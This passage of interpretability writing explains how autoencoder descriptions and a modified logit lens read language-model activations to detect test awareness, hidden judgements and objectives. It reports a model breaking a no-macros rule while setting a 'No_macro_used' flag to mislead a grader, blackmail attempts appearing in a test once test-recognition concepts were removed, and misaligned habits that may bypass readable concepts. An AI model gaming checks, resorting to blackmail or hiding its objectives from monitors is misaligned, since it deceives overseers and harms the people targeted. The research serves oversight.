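Counting a response as aware after a single hit makes false alarms likely. If the grader misjudged one description in 1,000, about 5% of responses would be wrongly counted as aware. The researchers therefore ran the same measurement on 50 real programming sessions. It flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Measured awareness also rose when they pushed the model's activations toward test recognition and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven.

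The measure can also miss awareness of being tested that a model states openly. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less awareness than the written responses expressed, because the sample of 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage. The measure is more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

The same method revealed a case that looked more deliberate in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the visible output contained no such reasoning.

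### How accurate the descriptions are

Researchers can check an autoencoder's claims about the text a model is reading because they have that text. The Decoder reports that the autoencoder's claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, and its claims about specific details only 24%. Its output for a passage about a Korean dynasty, for example, might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average.

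The researchers tested for a hidden code between the two networks by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the descriptions' ordinary meaning seems to have carried most of the information.

None of these checks can verify a claim about what the model is thinking. That requires independent evidence, which researchers found in one case. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that the training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such data.

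### Concepts a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a version of the logit lens that works in earlier layers. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in its activations at position t would affect the last layer at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

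Multiplying an activation vector by this matrix before applying the logit lens gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later. For the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the predicted answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

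The part of the activations that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of their variation, but this kind of reasoning depended mostly on that part. Swapping only that part of an intermediate concept changed 61% of answers as intended. Swapping everything else changed 28% of answers, but this fell to 6% when the researchers kept the readable part fixed.

Other computations bypass the readable part. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. In another test, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers.

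A learned optimizer could likewise apply its objective as a practised habit, so that the objective guides every step without appearing among the readable concepts. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the part of the activations that holds these concepts.

The lens can still reveal influences on a decision. In a blackmail test like the one above, the researchers removed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. In most responses the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only one of the things that had kept it from attempting blackmail.

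### Text and activations as evidence for the four parts

| Part | Evidence from the text | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Shows most of a long search, but can omit candidates that fit in one forward pass | Shows intermediate results and planned words, but often not the operations or branches they belong to |
| Evaluating | Gives verdicts and sometimes reasons, until training removes them | Can show an unwritten judgement, but a probe may be picking up difficulty or the prompt instead |
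| Objective | Usually repeats the assigned task | Can suggest an unstated objective, which researchers then have to test by changing it |
| Selecting | Shows backtracking and the final choice, but not always the reason | Can show what tipped the choice, if changing it also changes the choice |

The written chain of thought is usually a better source than activations for studying how a model generates candidates. It shows the candidates in order, with the operations that produced them, and a reader can check each one. Activations are most useful within a single forward pass. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, Gurnee and colleagues' lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top of its rankings in successively later layers.

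Selection is easier to test in activations than in text because researchers can reverse it. Gurnee and colleagues told a model how its previous choice between A and B had turned out and asked it to choose again. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a good outcome and "switch" after a bad one, and swapping the two in the activations reversed the model's choice. Deleting a sentence such as "Go back to the start" from a chain of thought tests something similar, but this is possible only if the model wrote the sentence.

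Activations matter more for finding a model's evaluations and objectives, because the model can leave both out of its text. The text still helps researchers decide which activations to read. An autoencoder produces about 500 tokens to describe one activation vector, so describing one layer at every token of a 10,000-token chain of thought would take 5 million tokens. A researcher who suspected that a model preferred Countdown solutions ending in a subtraction could instead start with the few places where the model wrote two correct solutions and kept one.
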